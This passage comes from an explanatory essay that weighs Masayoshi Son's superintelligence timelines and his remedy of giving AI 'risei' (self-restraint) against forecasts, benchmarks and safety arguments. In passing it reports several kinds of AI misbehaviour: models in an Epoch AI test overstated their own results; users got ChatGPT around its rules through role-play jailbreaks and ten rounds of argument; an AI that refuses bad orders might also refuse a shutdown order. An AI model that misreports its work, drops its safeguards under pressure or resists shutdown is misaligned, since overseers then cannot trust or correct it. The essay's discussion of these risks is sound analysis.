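In June 2026, Son gave his boldest date yet. Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC interview, reports that he expected superintelligence within two years. He said that the ten-year estimate he gave publicly in 2024 had been deliberately cautious and that he had privately expected four. Both the private estimate and the new one point to 2028, so by his account he hadn't changed his mind. Nobody can verify the private estimate, but if he held it, he expected superintelligence in 2028 while telling shareholders that AGI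 would come between 2027 and 2029.

His annual message, dated June 24, 2026, is vaguer. Son, then 68, wrote that he wanted to bring ASI to life in his seventies, which leaves him until 2037. The message no longer includes the figure of 10,000, which makes his definition of ASI easier to meet. But it also requires ASI to act in harmony with human reason and morality, which makes the definition harder to meet. The following month he predicted that AI-related industries would replace about 20% of world GDP in 2040 (Fortune, 2026).

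Son probably became more optimistic about the timing, as many people in AI have. Comparing only the dates overstates the change, because he was no longer forecasting the same thing.

### The forecast against AI in late 2026

The prediction about exams has held up best. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, designed to be hard for AI. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable scored 74.2% with tools. Son's "few years" looks like a good guess, though these scores don't quite prove that AI comes first in every subject.

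AI has also solved problems whose answers were unknown. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A month later, the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, was proved with AI. People who told Son that a machine could never outdo the humans who built it were wrong, at least in mathematics.

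Son's 2028 date depends on AI models designing smarter successors until human engineers can no longer keep up. He told CNBC he had learned from Sam Altman and OpenAI's engineers that one model was designing the next. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models with Quartz, but it pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, which had helped debug its own training. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, but Anthropic said it did not yet have a system that could design and develop its successor by itself.

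Epoch AI, a research group, tested a small part of that ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes how the group gave models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them. This is only one task, and the models are improving quickly. But Son's chain of self-designed models depends on inventing better ways to train AI, which is a different skill from writing most of a company's code.

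In October 2023, Son said he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade. Others also expected AGI in the usual sense that soon. The Fortune article on his speech mentions Elon Musk's warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025. But Son may have been the only one who expected AI with ten times the intelligence of all humanity by 2033.

Forecasters polled in 2026 were much more cautious than Son. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047. These dates are not directly comparable with Son's because the milestone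 is different. It covers so many occupations that one which is hard to automate could delay it for years, but it is still far below Son's standard of ten times the sum of humanity. The median expert therefore expected a much smaller achievement 17 years after Son's original deadline for AGI. The forecasters answered in April and May, before the mathematical proofs of that autumn, and some may since have moved closer to his view.

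## What Son said about danger and regulation

Son's presentation on June 21, 2023 dealt only with the benefits of superintelligence. He said it would prevent traffic accidents, protect people from disease and disaster, and supply food, clothing and energy at almost no cost. Two shareholders asked about the dangers afterward.

The first shareholder had read that Elon Musk and Apple thought AI developers were proceeding without enough checks and should stop. The shareholder probably meant an open letter from March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed it, but Apple had not.

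Son replied that he agreed with Altman that regulation was necessary. According to SoftBank Group's transcript, he said that if the wrong people misused superintelligence, the results could in a sense be more frightening than the atomic bomb. He wanted people to debate rules against such misuse and then adopt them. He offered traffic laws as a model, saying that speed limits, red lights and bans on drunk driving keep traffic reasonably safe, even though accidents still happen. But he thought it would be going too far to call the car itself evil, because the societies that adopted it soonest had grown richer. He said AI's progress must not stop, and that people should correct its course as it advances.

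The second shareholder had enjoyed the talk of superhuman machines but was unnerved by the thought of a war between AI and humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. Son said the risk was real and the film had frightened him too. But he believed that regulation and other precautions could prevent the danger if people started early, because leading engineers and scientists already understood it.

Son then said that a few percent of people are always bad, and that an AI that remains only a tool will serve them just as it serves anyone else. He said AI should therefore have reason as well as intelligence, and restrain itself.

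### Cars and atomic bombs

Son's two comparisons imply very different kinds of regulation. Most countries let nearly any adult drive after passing a test, and they have improved their traffic rules by learning from crashes. This approach is tolerable because no single crash is a catastrophe. Governments try to limit nuclear weapons to a few states, however, and nobody proposes to find the right rules for them by trial and error. If superintelligence could be worse than the atomic bomb, rules written after the first accidents may come too late.

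The car comparison shows that an industry can survive strict rules. But Son didn't propose any particular rule for AI or say who should enforce one. Altman had been more specific that May, when he suggested to US senators that a new agency license the most capable models.

Son has since argued for spreading superintelligence as widely as possible. Sen (2026), in *Masayoshi Son Says AI Access Should Be 'Human Right'*, quotes him as calling access "almost like a human right." He warned that in 30 years any village or country without it would be "dramatically left out." His worry about inequality is reasonable, but universal access would include the bad few percent, and even 1% of humanity is 80 million people. If superintelligence is as dangerous as a bomb, it is safe to give to everyone only if his remedy makes it reliably refuse to do harm.

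### Reason as well as intelligence

The Japanese word Son used for reason, *risei*, also means self-control, and a person who flies into a rage is said to lose their *risei*. This meaning is lost in SoftBank Group's English version of his 2023 annual message. There, he hopes to give AI "the capability of reasoning," which sounds like making it more intelligent. On the previous page, he says that computers have already developed the ability to reason, so an English reader could easily conclude that AI already had what Son hoped to give it.

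Son's main evidence that AI could have *risei* was his own experience with ChatGPT. It refused to answer improper questions, and on political questions it said it was neutral. OpenAI had trained it to follow these rules. That would be good enough if the rules always held, but in 2023 users often got around them, for example by telling the chatbot to play a character who had no rules. Son's own late-night debate, in which ChatGPT gave up its objections after more than ten rounds, is not encouraging either. A chatbot can also be trained to call itself neutral whether or not its answers are. Testing its neutrality would require comparing what it tells people on different sides of the same question.

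He also cited his patents on an "emotion engine," which dated back to Pepper, a humanoid robot that SoftBank unveiled in 2014. He said he had applied for many and already held several. Patent offices judge whether an invention is new, so the patents don't show that the engine would restrain a superintelligence. Earlier in the meeting, Son had told shareholders that Pepper could recite prepared lines but hardly hold a conversation, because the AI of the time was so crude.

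### Misuse and machines with their own aims

The shareholder who mentioned *Terminator* was asking about machines that turn on people, which could happen without a bad person ordering it. Son's remedy is much better suited to people misusing AI. An AI that refuses to help make a biological weapon can stop a terrorist the police have never heard of.

An AI that pursues harmful aims of its own is a different problem, which researchers call misalignment. Self-restraint is a poor safeguard against it, since an AI with harmful aims has no reason to hold back. Son could answer that developers should give AI good aims. Most safety researchers would agree, but that leaves open how to do so and how to check that it has been done.

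The remedy also has a drawback, because an AI that can refuse a bad order can also refuse a good one, such as an order to shut down, while a tool would obey both. Developers who want an AI to resist criminals but still accept correction have to teach it whose orders to follow and when, which is much harder than teaching it to refuse.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reasonable. In 2023 Son left that decision to the good conscience of developers, so in ChatGPT's case OpenAI decided. Governments may disagree with a company's choices and with one another. For instance, helping to organize a protest is ordinary in some countries but a crime in others.

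Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son believes superintelligence may arrive sooner* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Son expected AI to build OpenAI's next model, because humans would no longer be smart enough. The developers whose conscience he relied on would then have to trust one AI to pass good values on to the next, or check AI work they could no longer follow.

### The case for speed

In his annual message, Son repeats his warning in milder terms. He writes that abuse of unconstrained AI could be "devastating" and that the world needs the right rules, but he does not mention the atomic bomb or the war with machines. He adds that it would be unfortunate if "an excessive fear of risk were to lead to ..." and urges people to advance AI boldly while making adjustments.

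Press reports of his October 2023 keynote stress adoption even more. Fortune quotes him as saying that telling people not to use AI is like telling them not to drive a car or use electricity. In June he had used the car comparison differently, to explain why AI needed rules. Fortune's article discusses the danger only through other people's warnings, but Son may have mentioned risk too, since reporters quote only a few lines of a long speech. His audience was also different, because he was trying to persuade business customers to use AI rather than answering a worried shareholder's question about *Terminator*.

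Fortune quotes several warnings, including one from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI. In May 2023, Hinton said that developers were very close to building machines more intelligent than people, and asked, "How do we survive that?" Hinton and Son had similar expectations of how intelligent AI would become, but they disagreed about whether people could count on something far more intelligent than themselves to treat them well.

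Many people in the industry shared Son's optimism. More than 1,300 AI experts signed a letter that summer calling AI "a force for good, not a threat to humanity," and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman called the proposed six-month pause "foolish" and "anti-humanist." Son told shareholders that speeding up AI would reduce human misery. The best argument for their side is that if superintelligence can cure diseases and end traffic accidents, more people will die if it is delayed.

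About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the people now alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a rough calculation suggests that delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only road deaths, about 1.2 million a year, a reduction of 0.015 points would be enough. So the benefits Son describes are not enough by themselves to justify rejecting a delay. He also needs to show that a delay would do little to reduce the danger.

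### From Seoul to Kyoto

In December 2025 Son met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, in Seoul and repeated his goldfish comparison. RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025) reports that this time he added that superintelligence would treat people much as people treat their pets, keeping them happy and living peacefully with them. Digital Watch's *Son warns of vast AI leap as SoftBank outlines future risks* reports that Lee admitted to feeling uneasy.

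Lee had some reason to be. A pet's life can be very pleasant, but that depends on the owner, and the pet can do nothing about a bad one. Son assumed the machine would be kind, which his remedy is supposed to ensure.

The following July, Son was still scornful of doubters, though he was talking about investors' fears of a bubble, not safety. "Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward," he told executives in Tokyo, as Newsday (2026) reports. In the Japanese saying, when people spit at the sky, the spit falls back on their own faces.

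In a speech in Kyoto on October 4, 2026, Son said that superintelligence could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*). He added, "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," and said that countries had to build trust in order to control the threat. Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic and linked it to recent security breaches by AI models.

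The Kyoto warning was unusual compared with what he had been saying that year, but he had already warned about the wrong people misusing superintelligence in June 2023, and in stronger language. In Kyoto he added a call for countries to cooperate. In 2023 he had spoken of rules and of developers' good conscience, but not of relations between states. IT之家's *软银集团孙正义罕见发出AI安全警告，呼吁各国携手应对威胁* (2026) also reports him saying that countries must jointly face a far greater threat from powerful AI models.

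The setting was not ideal for this appeal. Son shared the stage with Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office and had come to launch a declaration, endorsed by 17 countries, on using AI to speed up scientific research. 卜, in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告*, lists Japan, South Korea, Britain and Germany among the countries represented on stage, but not China, whose companies make the best publicly downloadable AI models. An agreement to keep superintelligence out of the wrong hands would be hard to enforce without China.

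### Against slowing down

By then some AI companies were themselves raising the possibility of slowing down. Asianet Newsable reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. In September, the podcast notes in Patel's *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real* called the debate over AI safety and regulation the biggest story in technology.

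Son addressed the danger of AI in an interview for a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone, released no later than October 13. The host, Christine Anderson, told him that OpenAI itself, of which SoftBank owned about 13%, thought the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. According to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, Son said he did not favor slowing down, because technological progress was itself the solution. He said people should use technology to defend against cyberattacks, and teach AI agents to be good-hearted as well as powerful. nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) summarizes this part of the interview in the same way, though it also credits him with remarks that 华尔街见闻 attributes to Blackstone's chairman, Stephen Schwarzman.

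Son had a lot of money at stake in this answer, since a slowdown could hurt OpenAI's value. But in June 2023, more than a year before SoftBank first invested in OpenAI, he had also opposed stopping, so the OpenAI stake can't fully explain his position. He already owned Arm then, though, and was preparing to list it as an AI company.

Son is probably right that better technology will help. Defenders can use AI to find security holes before attackers do, and researchers can use it to study other models. But OpenAI was concerned about timing. If each new model arrives before anyone knows how to monitor the last one, progress adds to the problem as well as supplying tools to solve it. Developers might slow down to let those tools catch up.

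Son's favorite comparison, the rules of the road, allows for this. He used it again in the interview, citing drunk driving, red lights and keeping to one side. In 2023 his first example was the speed limit.
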